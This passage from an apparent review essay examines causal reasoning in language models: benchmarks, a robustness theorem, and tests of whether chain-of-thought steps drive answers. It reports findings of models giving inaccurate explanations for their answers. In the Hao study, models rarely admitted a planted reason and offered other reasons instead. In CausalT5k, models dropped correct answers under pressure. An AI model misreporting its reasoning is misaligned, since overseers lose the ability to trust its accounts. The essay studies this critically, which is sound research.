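The questions are very easy, though, and Zečević and colleagues object that worked examples give the model the procedure. They also found that some weaker models improved with the examples only because they answered "yes" to every question, which was right 75% of the time on a related set.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) addressed the harder question of whether a network could learn from passive data how to discover causes. They trained a network to imitate an expert who intervened on each of five variables in turn, then used the results to choose the intervention that would most increase a target variable. The causal graph changed between episodes, but in training the variable D never affected E, even indirectly. In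 the test, E depended most strongly on D. The network still earned close to the maximum reward. Simple rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever intervention had given the highest value, matched the expert's choices less closely than the network did.

This is compatible with the hierarchy theorem because the network could intervene during the test. It had learned how to experiment, and its experiments provided the information that observation alone could not. The training data also contained an expert's experiments, which most records of events do not.

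The same researchers tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model with no training beyond next-token prediction. In a text game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the model had to alter them to find out which one of these properties determined the reward. The prompt contained four solved examples, and in each the reward depended on one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the reward depended on the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

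Agents can even learn from explanations what they could not learn from experience alone. In another experiment, the rewarded object was always unusual in colour, shape and texture at once, so experience alone could not show which property mattered. Agents that had also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the unusual colour, shape and texture no longer belonged to the same object. Text on the internet is full of explanations, which may be the best reason to expect a model to learn more from it than from a table of observations.

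*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) argues that pre-training works like an experiment. In the method of difference, an experimenter changes one circumstance, keeps the others fixed and sees whether the phenomenon changes. Pietsch treats the preceding tokens as the circumstances and the next token as the phenomenon. Given enough text from varied contexts, a model can learn which words make a difference to what comes next.

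This account explains why models need so much varied text better than it explains how they learn about causes. Nobody holds the rest of a passage fixed while changing one word, and a word that makes a difference to the next word may not name anything that makes a difference in the world. For example, if newspapers often mention ice cream and drowning together in hot weather, "ice cream" will help to predict "drowning". Pietsch accepts that the learned structure matches the world only if the training text is suitable.

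The hierarchy theorem therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning causal effects from reports of experiments. To establish an effect that nothing in its text implies, a model would still need to experiment or reason from sound assumptions, as would a person who had only read about the subject.

### What robustness requires

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt reasoned in the opposite direction, from an agent's ability to cope with distribution shifts to what it must have learned. Their theorem, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), concerns an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on its environment. The shifts are interventions that change how variables in the environment get their values, and random mixtures of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared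 with the best policy for that shift.

Suppose that the agent's regret is at most δ under every such shift. Suppose also that its decision does not influence the environmental variables on which utility depends, and that no single policy is best whatever the probabilities in the environment. Then, for almost all such environments, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect utility. The errors in the model's probabilities shrink to zero as δ does, and if the agent has no regret, the graph and probabilities are exact.

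A simple bet illustrates the method of proof. An agent bets at even odds on whether it will rain. We make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent switches its bet from "dry" to "rain" when q reaches 0.375, it must be treating the natural chance of rain as 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. With enough mixtures of this kind, we can work out the whole causal model from the points at which a robust agent switches its decision.

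The theorem partly supports the argument about language models, since an agent without a good causal model must do badly under some shift. But it requires low regret under *every* shift in a very large set. A language model that copes with new names but fails on scrambled text does not meet this requirement, so the theorem does not show that it has a causal model. The failure does not show that it lacks one either, because it could have an accurate causal model of part of the problem, or make mistakes in using its causal model. The theorem also shows only that someone could recover a causal model from the agent's decisions, not how the agent stores this information.

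### Renaming the variables

Many tests of existing models use CLadder, the benchmark that includes the alarm clock story. Jin and colleagues released it in 2023. For each problem, a program chooses a causal graph, a question type and a set of probabilities, calculates the answer, and writes the problem in English, ending with a yes-or-no question. The ten question types cover all three of Pearl's levels.

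In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the variable names in CLadder questions with X1, X2 and so on, but left the probabilities unchanged. They tested five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters on 1,500 questions about familiar things. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| Intervention | 61.8 | 54.2 |
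| Counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 |

The 7.6-point loss on interventional questions is what we would expect if the models partly relied on what they knew about topics such as smoking and cancer. The loss was larger for some topics on which people have strong prior beliefs, reaching 21.3 points for vaccines. Nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average. Replacing invented words with placeholders made almost no difference.

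Yu and Zhou argue that if placeholders simply made questions harder to read, accuracy would have fallen on associational questions too. But accuracy on those questions was already at chance, so it could hardly have fallen further. The result for invented words has the same weakness, because on those interventional questions one of the five models always answered "no", another nearly always answered "yes", and the other three scored near chance.

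The models also had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that Yu and Zhou tested separately, lost 3.2 points. And the replacement procedure garbled some questions. One original question was whether taking all assigned drugs will increase the chance of freckles. In the altered version, freckles are X3 in the premises and X2 in the question, so the question has no good answer.

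Yu and Zhou found much larger losses when they replaced every noun in two sets of commonsense questions. The nine larger models lost 29.6 points on CRASS and 18.0 on e-CARE. These losses are poor evidence of spurious correlations, because the nouns in commonsense questions are part of the logical structure, and even a perfect reasoner would do worse without them. For example, whether something breaks when it falls depends on whether it is a glass or a pillow.

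Stronger models don't need meaningful variable names, at least on simple problems. Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave models a description of a graph with two or three variables named with random letters, described an intervention, and asked whether one variable would still affect another. For example, if A causes B and someone sets B from outside, changing A no longer changes B. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was between 93% and 100%, depending on the graph and the variable.

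### Patterns left by the question generator

A high score on CLadder may also come from regularities in how the program generates its questions, and Clarke and colleagues found several. Many questions about average effects give two probabilities and ask whether a treatment increases an outcome, so comparing them gives the answer. This is also the correct method when nothing confounds the treatment and the outcome. In questions about collider bias, the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one variable affects another or if it does *not*. Four open models that scored between 52% and 64% on new CLadder questions all scored above 94% after fine-tuning on 16,000 public examples.

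Clarke and colleagues then removed information from the questions. Deleting the background and the description of the graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Deleting probabilities made the answers impossible to calculate, yet accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". The researchers conclude that the models most likely saw CLadder data in training and learned its superficial patterns.

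A model following a stable procedure would probably not be so sensitive to a single word. The other deletions are weaker evidence, because a model can often guess the missing graph from a familiar story, and without the probabilities it can still guess that smoking makes cancer more likely. Relying on background knowledge in this way is a different fault from having learned the patterns of one question generator.

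Some of the detailed results also fit badly with the conclusion. The random forest got every collider question right from superficial features, so a model that had learned the generator's patterns should do best on these questions. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 got 94.5% of them right, but GPT-5.2 got only 58.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 69.7%. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 76.3% to 91.7%, a surprisingly large gain if the model was mainly recognising cues in the wording.

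GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on CLadder's invented-word questions and 95.2% on those that contradict common sense, about the same as on the familiar ones. By contrast, the smaller models in Caliper, which answered immediately, lost accuracy without familiar names. But the same program wrote all of the CLadder questions, so GPT-5.5 may still have relied on patterns in how the program writes them.

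Clarke and colleagues then tested the models on CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which they interpret as a failure to generalise. But their random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. If the commercial models had been using the same superficial features, they should have done well too, and Clarke and colleagues accept that the models were probably not using that combination of features. It is also odd that models as different as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning all scored near chance. The prompt, which asked for a one-word answer, or the benchmark's answer key may partly explain this.

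### Tempting associations

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios closer to the causal claims people meet in ordinary life. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they also have more experience and train harder. In 1,360 of the 5,147 cases, an association suggests a causal claim, but the correct judgement is to reject it. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the claim in 17.3% of these cases, GPT-5.2 in 3.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 1.5%.

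A model that rejected every causal claim would get a perfect score on those cases, so the rates are hard to interpret without a test on valid claims. Geng and colleagues ran such a test on a separate set of 100 cases. Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. GPT-5.2 rejected all the invalid claims and accepted 90% of the valid ones, so general scepticism probably doesn't explain its low error rate.

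When Geng and colleagues pressured the models to change their answers, GPT-5.2 changed 12.7% of its initially correct answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 75.2%.

In another set of 1,000 cases, five models identified the flaw in the causal claim 77% to 91% of the time. Yet in about half of all cases, they named the flaw and then gave a final answer that did not fit it. For example, a model might explain that experience accounts for the golfers' scores and still credit the ball. This measure may also count answers that do not accept the bad claim outright, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a mismatch in 55.2% of these cases but accepted few of the tempting claims in the larger set. Even so, a model that correctly identifies the flaw does not necessarily base its answer on it.

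## The causal graph of instruction, reasoning and answer

Bao and colleagues devised a test of whether a model bases its answer on its written steps, but they applied it only to ordinary language models. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models in *Correlation or Causation*. For each pair of model and task, they draw a graph of what affects the answer. They conclude from these graphs that the reasoning of ordinary models is "not causal but rather statistical".

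### Altering one part at a time

The test uses three variables. The instruction (Z) is the wording that accompanies the question, such as a request to act as a maths teacher. The written steps (X) are the solution the model sets out, and the answer (Y) is its final line. Reasoning models have a fourth variable, the thinking (T), a long exploratory passage they write before the steps.

The question stays the same whatever else in the prompt changes. If the task is to multiply 858 by 624, those two numbers remain. An effect of the instruction on the answer is therefore an effect of the surrounding wording, which should make no difference. The question should affect the answer, but the graph has no variable for it.

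To test how the steps affect the answer, the researchers corrupt the steps the model wrote and let it finish. In arithmetic, they replace the numbers with random digits. For example, the correct steps for 858 × 624 are 858 × 4 = 3,432, 858 × 20 = 17,160 and 858 × 600 = 514,800, which add up to 535,392. If 3,432 becomes 7,918, a model that adds up the written products will get the wrong total. In logic problems, the researchers negate the last third of the statements. To test how the instruction affects the answer, they keep the original steps and add a false hint to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is 535,892".

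The average treatment effect (ATE) of corrupting the steps is the resulting change in accuracy:

ATE = E(Y | do(X)) − E(Y),

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and everything except X stays fixed. Fu and colleagues then divide the size of the drop by the largest drop possible, which is the original accuracy. This gives the relative average treatment effect (R-ATE). If one model falls from 90% to zero and another from 70% to zero, both have an R-ATE of 100%. Fu and colleagues warn that R-ATEs are not comparable across different interventions. Arithmetic and logic tasks are therefore hard to compare, because random digits and negated statements may do very different amounts of damage.

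They use McNemar's test to judge whether chance could explain a drop. The test counts only the questions that the model got right one time and wrong the other. If the intervention made no difference, these questions should be about as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. If eight questions change and all go from right to wrong, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. This is below the researchers' threshold of 0.01, so they would draw an arrow in the graph.

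### Four graphs

Two possible arrows into the answer give four graphs:

| Graph | Do corrupted steps lower accuracy? | Does a false hint lower accuracy? | Fu and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons from its steps |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The steps explain an answer reached some other way |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of reasoning and explaining |
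| Isolation | No | No | The model has memorised the answer |

DeepSeek-R1's causal graph on three-digit multiplication is a chain. The model solved 99.0% of the 500 problems normally, 98.8% with corrupted thinking, 65.2% with corrupted steps and 98.2% with a false hint. The R-ATE for the steps is (0.990 − 0.652) / 0.990, or 34.1%. It is 0.2% for the thinking and 0.8% for the hint, and neither is significant, so the only arrow into the answer comes from the steps.

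The name "causal chain" overstates this result. In an ideal causal chain, the steps fully determine the answer, but R1 still got about two thirds as many answers right as usual when its steps contained the wrong numbers. It could have relied on its intact thinking or recalculated the product from the question. Similarly, when Fu and colleagues corrupted the thinking, R1 still had correct steps to work from. None of their tests corrupts both the thinking and the steps at once.

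GPT-3.5 has a common cause graph on six-digit addition. Corrupting its reasoning steps lowered its accuracy from 78.2% to 76.4%, and giving it perfect steps lowered its accuracy to 76.8%, but neither change was significant. A false hint cut its accuracy to 22.8%, and rewriting the instruction to give it a role other than maths teacher cut its accuracy to 53.2%.

Bao and colleagues also found other evidence that GPT-3.5's steps had little effect on its answers to addition problems. It got 96.2% right without writing any steps, more than it did with them. In 64.8% of cases it wrote incorrect steps but gave the right answer, as did GPT-4 in 74.4%. Such mismatches between steps and answer were much rarer, between 0% and 18%, on the tasks where Bao and colleagues had found a causal chain. This suggests that the graphs reflect a real difference in how the steps relate to the answers, although addition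 was the only task on which these two models had a common cause graph.

Fu and colleagues tested five ordinary models and five reasoning models on six tasks: addition, multiplication, a set of maths problems and three sets of logic problems. They found a causal chain in 9 of the 30 model-task pairings for ordinary models (30%) and 19 of the 30 for reasoning models (63%). The steps or thinking affected the answer in 16 pairings for ordinary models and 28 for reasoning models. The two groups differ in more than the presence of thinking, since four of the ordinary models date from 2023 or earlier and the number of causal chains also varied with how each reasoning model had been trained.

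Even if we accept every graph, "not causal but rather statistical" describes the ordinary models poorly. Fu and colleagues say that full connection represents "statistical correlation rather than genuine causal relationships", but they found the arrow from instruction to answer by adding a hint and watching the answers change, which shows that the hint is a cause. The hint's influence is unwanted, but it is as causal as the steps' influence.

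### When a model repairs its steps

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, corrupting the reasoning steps lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, but GPT-4's only from 94.6% to 93.2%. Fu and colleagues therefore assign GPT-3.5 the ideal graph and GPT-4 the one they interpret as memorisation. But GPT-4 might have reached the right answers without memorisation, by noticing and correcting the wrong numbers or by solving the problems again from the questions, which were still in the prompt.

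Bao and colleagues' results make memorisation an unlikely explanation. If GPT-4 had memorised the answers, it should have been able to give them without writing any steps. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent when it answered directly, with its own steps and with corrupted steps. It also includes Fu and colleagues' graph. ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA are the logic tasks.

| Task | Direct answer | Own steps | Corrupted steps | Graph |
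|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.4 | Common cause |
| Multiplication | 48.8 | 81.6 | 4.0 | Causal chain |
| GSM8K | 49.6 | 94.6 | 93.2 | Isolation |
| ProofWriter | 55.2 | 70.8 | 62.6 | Causal chain |
| FOLIO | 70.1 | 68.6 | 63.7 | Isolation |
| LogiQA | 70.2 | 68.8 | 68.3 | Isolation |

On LogiQA, GPT-4 did no better with reasoning steps than without them, so it isn't surprising that corrupting them did little harm. On GSM8K, writing steps raised its accuracy by 45 points, yet corrupting them barely lowered it. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 redid the calculations before answering. It may also have followed the wording of the corrupted steps, which still described the right operations, in which case its answer depended on the steps but not on the numbers in them.

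GPT-3.5's ideal graph may be less impressive than it looks. The last line of a GSM8K solution normally states the result, so a model could get the answer by copying the last number. Such a model's accuracy would fall to almost zero when the digits were random and rise to 100% when the steps were correct, and GPT-3.5 scored 1.8% and 100% in these two cases.

Bao and colleagues classified the causal graph for GPT-4 on GSM8K as a causal chain, because giving the model correct reasoning steps raised its accuracy from 94.8% to 100%. Fu and colleagues counted only drops in accuracy as effects, so they classified the same model and task as isolation. The two papers share four models and six tasks, and their graphs differ for 7 of the 24 combinations.

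Bao and colleagues had also seen models abandon corrupted reasoning. When the researchers swapped the names in a problem or changed the order of the steps, the models typically started afresh, so the researchers chose corruptions that models would follow. But a stronger model may notice a corruption that a weaker one follows, and the test will then miss the influence of the stronger model's steps.

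In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that reasoning models commonly recover in this way. They interrupted the reasoning of nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters at one of five points, altered the text and let the same model continue. The seven alterations included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. They sampled eight continuations of each altered text and counted the model as recovered if at least five were right.

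The models nearly always recovered from interruptions to their reasoning, except for the smallest. One model was solving an algebra problem when a paragraph about the American Civil War was inserted. It wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and went back to the problem. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The reasoning model QwQ-32B got 99.8% right after one wrong step and 99.1% after five, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

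The alterations had large effects on what the models wrote next, even though QwQ-32B's accuracy alone might suggest that its answers did not depend on its reasoning. Expressions of doubt became more common for about five sentences, and the Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ-32B's reasoning more than two and a half times as long. Small changes to the text could also affect the answers. When the researchers inserted the start of an unrelated train of thought early in a logic problem, adding the word "Wait" after it raised the recovery rate by an average of 20.5 percentage points.

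Similarly, opening a window in a room with a thermostat may leave the temperature unchanged because the heating runs more to compensate. Someone who recorded only the temperature would conclude that the window had no effect, but measuring fuel use would reveal one.

The experiment does not prove that GPT-4 repaired its steps on GSM8K. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, and most of their alterations left the earlier reasoning intact. Both choices make recovery easier than it is when every number is random.

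Newer models also vary in how they handle a wrong number. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models on completing partial solutions to 100 GSM8K problems, each solution containing one false calculation. One solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54, as the problem required, and answered 27 instead of 28. Another solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash labeled this a typo, recalculated it as 33 and got the problem right.

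The false calculations lowered the accuracy of Ministral 3B, the smallest model, from 80% to 22%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did as well as before. By Fu and colleagues' criterion, Ministral 3B would show the clearest evidence of reasoning from the written steps, even though it was the worst at detecting errors in them.

Self-correction affects the interpretation of individual graphs more than the overall comparison. It didn't hide the influence of the written reasoning in 28 of the reasoning models' 30 graphs. Reclassifying GPT-4 on GSM8K as a causal chain would raise the total for ordinary models only from 9 to 10.

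### Significant effects and large effects

On addition, R1's graph is almost a causal chain. A false hint lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 97.8%, or nine questions out of 500 (an R-ATE of 1.8%). The drop was significant under McNemar's test, so the graph is classified as a full connection. Corrupting the reasoning steps had an R-ATE of 72.1%, about 40 times as large, but both effects appear as the same kind of arrow in the graph.

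Corrupting GPT-4's reasoning steps on FOLIO had an R-ATE of 7.1%, but the graph has no arrow for this effect. FOLIO has only 204 problems, and a drop of ten right answers was not statistically significant because some answers also changed from wrong to right. The effect was about four times as large as the effect of R1's hint, but the evidence for it was weaker. A missing arrow may therefore mean only that the test was too small to detect an effect.

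In Bao and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 solved one multiplication problem out of 500. No corruption could have lowered that score significantly, so the tests assigned the model the isolation graph. Bao and colleagues say that answers in this category may be random. Fu and colleagues' interpretation would imply that the model had memorised its answers, even though almost all of them were wrong.

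Fu and colleagues could reply that any yes-or-no graph needs a threshold, and that they publish R-ATEs to show the sizes of the effects. The contrast between R1 and GPT-4 also remains under a different threshold. If an arrow required an R-ATE of at least 5%, regardless of statistical significance, R1 would have a causal chain on all six tasks instead of five, and GPT-4 on three instead of two.

A further problem is that Fu and colleagues treat any rise in accuracy as zero. When GPT-3.5 was given four solved examples, a false hint significantly raised its accuracy on multiplication, by 5.8 points. Bao and colleagues counted this as an effect of the instruction, but Fu and colleagues did not, and their graph for the same case is a causal chain. It is unclear why a false hint would help, but if the answer should not depend on the hint, a change in either direction shows that it does.

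### Whether to believe a hint

People who say "I think the answer is 12" often have a reason to. If such suggestions are right more often than a model's own reasoning, the model can do best by following them, just as the hypothetical model that misread one problem in five did best by following the wording. Every hint in these experiments is false, so following hints looks like a fault even though it works well in ordinary use.

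This defence doesn't work well for GPT-3.5's additions. The model could do these sums almost perfectly without steps, so a hint could add little. Yet a false hint lowered its accuracy from 76.8% to 19.8% even when Bao and colleagues supplied perfect steps. A reasoner that weighed the hint as evidence should also rely on it more when it is less sure of its own answer. GPT-3.5 was much less accurate on the logic tasks, but the hint lowered its accuracy there by only 1.7 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that the steps in a logic problem usually end with a conclusion, whereas after digit-by-digit addition the model must still assemble the total.

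The test also prevents the model from discussing the hint in its steps, because the researchers take steps that the model wrote without a hint and place them after a prompt that contains one. A model that would normally have written "the user suggests 535,892, but that is wrong" cannot do so. An arrow from instruction to answer therefore shows that a hint *can* influence the answer without appearing in the steps, but not how often this happens when the model writes its steps after reading the hint.

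Newer models seem to be good at ignoring false claims, at least in simple arithmetic. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal added sentences such as "The problem author thinks 40 + 5 = 4" to correct partial solutions. This lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average, but GPT-5.2 lost nothing and Llama 3.1 8B lost 17 points. In one case, Ministral 8B reinterpreted the whole problem instead of adopting the false sum. The task was to find how many squats someone would do after adding five a day, and the model treated the daily increase as growing, so it answered 60 instead of 45.

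### Corrupted text as unusual input

Models rarely write steps full of random digits. If accuracy falls when they have to continue from such steps, the unfamiliar text might be the cause, and the result would be weak evidence about how they use their own reasoning.

Some of Bao and colleagues' results support this objection. When they gave Llama 2 70B correct steps for addition problems, its accuracy fell from 45.8% to 33.2%. GPT-3.5, after two solved examples, lost 12.8 points with correct steps and gained 6.2 with corrupted ones. All three changes were significant. Mistakes can't explain why correct steps lowered accuracy, so something else about the substituted text must have mattered.

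Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning, changing its style but not its content, and this generally lowered accuracy more than inserting errors did. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, often writing much less. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could distinguish paraphrased reasoning from the original with up to 99.6% accuracy.

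Part of this objection has a good reply. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) explains that a language model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token, is at least approximately a function of its input text. We can therefore learn what it would have written after different steps by changing the steps and running it again. So the effect of corrupted steps is real, however odd the text. It remains uncertain whether the model depends on its steps in the same way when it wrote them itself.

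A control condition can help separate the effects of errors from those of unfamiliar text. One of von Recum and colleagues' alterations was a *correct* step written by another model, and it did little harm to accuracy. A single unfamiliar step was evidently not a serious problem for these models, though Bao and colleagues' results suggest that replacing the entire solution can be.

### Hints inside the thinking

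The experiments described so far put hints in the prompt and errors in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put hints into the thinking of three reasoning models, as if the models had written them. They asked 50 questions whose answers almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein for "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". Each hint was an instruction to leave that item out, with either a plausible or an extreme reason. For Einstein, the plausible reason was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and the extreme one was that he was human and the model hated humans.

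The table shows the percentage of answers that still included the expected item.

| | No hint | Plausible hint | Extreme hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 43.6 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 13.9 | 7.8 |

Each figure comes from 5,000 answers, and the effects are far too large to be due to chance. What these models wrote in their thinking clearly influenced their answers.

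This is compatible with Fu and colleagues' finding that corrupting R1's thinking never had a significant effect on its answers, because the two experiments measured different things. Fu and colleagues kept R1's written steps fixed, so they measured only the direct effect of the thinking on the answer. Hao and colleagues let the models continue thinking and then answer, so their figures include every route by which the hint could have had an effect.

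The tasks also differed. A model can find and correct a wrong number in a multiplication problem because the number conflicts with the question. A list of great scientists has no correct answer, and "I should avoid Einstein" looks like a decision the model has already made. There was no error to correct, so self-correction could not hide the influence of the thinking as easily.

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left out the expected item. After an extreme hint, the models acknowledged the inserted reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases, depending on the model. After a plausible hint, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 14.2% of cases, R1 in 35.3% and Qwen3-235B in 70.9%. The models often gave a different explanation, such as wanting to include a variety of scientific fields.

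Some of these rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues report asking the question about all 30,000 answers that followed a hint, including those that had kept the expected item and so had no omission to explain. R1 kept the item in 43.6% of its answers after a plausible hint. If all its acknowledgements came from the other 56.4%, it gave the inserted reason in about 63% of the cases where it had left the item out. For extreme hints, the same correction would raise R1's rate only from 5.1% to about 7%.

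## Which steps and internal computations the answer depends on

The graphs that Bao, Fu and their colleagues drew treat all the written steps as one variable, so they cannot show which steps matter. Suppose a shop has 17 boxes of 12 pencils and 9 loose pencils, and a model works out the total like this:

1. The boxes hold 17 × 12 = 204 pencils.
2. Adding the 9 loose pencils gives 213.
3. To check, 10 × 12 = 120 and 7 × 12 = 84, which makes 204.
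4. So the total is 213.

The first two sentences contain the calculation, and the last two only repeat it. Replacing every number with random digits would alter all four in the same way.

### Cutting the reasoning short

One finer method stops the reasoning after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used it on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4, with two sets of maths problems, a set of logic puzzles and a set of science questions. After each cut, they added words such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and recorded the model's answer and its confidence. In the pencil example, a model might answer 204 after sentence 1 and 213 after each later sentence.

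Confidence usually jumped instead of building gradually. On the MATH-500 problems, the largest rise in gpt-oss-20b's confidence at a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the "commitment boundary" and describe the text after it as "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

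They also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition problems. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

This comparison is biased toward their conclusion. When they changed numbers before the boundary, they also deleted everything after it, so the model had no later text to help it recover. When they changed later numbers, they left the correct earlier ones in place. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so the later text can affect the answer.

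The boundary can also be located only after the reasoning is finished. If sentence 1 had wrongly given 194 and the check in sentence 3 had corrected it, the answer would have changed at sentence 3, and the boundary would probably have been there. Most checks after the boundary led to no correction, but that doesn't make them useless. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text has no function.

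Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, similarly truncated 1,880 correct solutions generated by four reasoning models. On average, between 61% and 93% of the steps came after the point at which the model could first answer correctly. These percentages may be high because Zhai, Yan and colleagues included problems that the model could have solved without any reasoning, which Scalena and colleagues left out.

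Zhai and colleagues also gave the shortened reasoning to GPT-4o-mini. With this model, the share of unnecessary steps in Qwen3-30B's solutions to MATH-500 problems fell from 91% to 31%. The opening steps were often enough for Qwen3 to reach the answer, but not for GPT-4o-mini, so Qwen3 was probably solving much of the problem internally rather than reading the solution from its own text.

### Removing one sentence at a time

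Another method removes a sentence and leaves everything else in place. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call their version AttriCoT. It measures how much less probable each later sentence becomes and fits a structural equation for each sentence t:

log P(sentence t) = γₜ + Σ αₛ,ₜ xₛ + Σ βᵣ,ₜ yᵣ.

Here xₛ is 1 if part s of the question is present and 0 if it is missing, and yᵣ is defined the same way for each earlier sentence r. In the pencil example, sentence 1 should have a large β in the equation for sentence 2, because the model is less likely to write "213" if it never wrote "204".

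By default, AttriCoT removes each part of the text once. This gives just enough measurements to determine the coefficients, so without the optional penalty on large coefficients, each β is the fall in log probability when that sentence is removed. These measurements can't be used to check whether the effects of several sentences add up, as the equation assumes.

Repetition makes this a serious limitation. "213" appears in both sentence 2 and sentence 4, so removing either one may hardly affect the final answer, and both will seem unimportant. Suppose removing either sentence alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the log probability of the answer by 6. Removing one sentence at a time would give each a coefficient of 0, while fitting the equation to all four combinations of keeping and removing the two sentences would give each a coefficient of 3.

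Wei and colleagues also tried removing randomly chosen pairs of parts from the text, testing as many pairs as the text had parts. For a text with 40 parts, this covers only about one in twenty of the 780 possible pairs. This method improved the results only slightly.

The AttriCoT paper tests its method on five datasets and four open reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. Each method's score is how much less probable the later text becomes after removing the parts that the method ranked as most important. On GSM8K, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of an earlier method called Thought Anchors. The scoring favours AttriCoT because it measures almost the same quantity that AttriCoT uses to rank the parts.

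When Wei and colleagues asked a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rank the parts of its own reasoning, its best score was 107, while AttriCoT scored 231. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 136 on the same reasoning. So reading a chain of thought seems to be a poor way to tell which sentences affect later ones.

Redundancy also affects tests of whether a step changes the final answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could often recover the correct answer from other steps after researchers altered or removed an important one. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) partly addresses this by measuring each step's effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers slightly changed. For example, the check in sentence 3 might have no effect when sentence 1 is correct but a large effect when sentence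 1 wrongly gives 207.

### Replacing a step inside the network

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation patching copies some activations from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used this method in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* to test whether a model's answer depends on the content of its written reasoning steps.

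The researchers gave the model facts about made-up words and asked it to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each intermediate word. They then changed one fact, so that one step led to a different word, and ran the model again. They copied the activations for the new word into the original run, at the place where the model had written the old one. If the model used that step, its answer should change to the word they had worked out in advance. This is a stricter test than a fall in accuracy, because random damage would rarely produce that word.

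When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched activations in the eighth of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, the model switched to the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases. It did so in about 11% of cases when they copied the same activations to a random position, and in 88.2% when they edited the written word instead. They conclude that text editing overstates how much models depend on their steps.

But patching may also understate this dependence. Patching the relevant fact in the prompt changed the answer as predicted in only 83% of cases, even though the correct answer depends on that fact. A patch at one layer also leaves traces of the old word in earlier layers, while an edit removes the word completely. Part of the gap between 76.9% and 88.2% may therefore come from the method.

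The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, depended less on its steps as the chains grew longer. Its rate of predicted switches fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, while the rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. Two models from one family are weak evidence about the effect of size.

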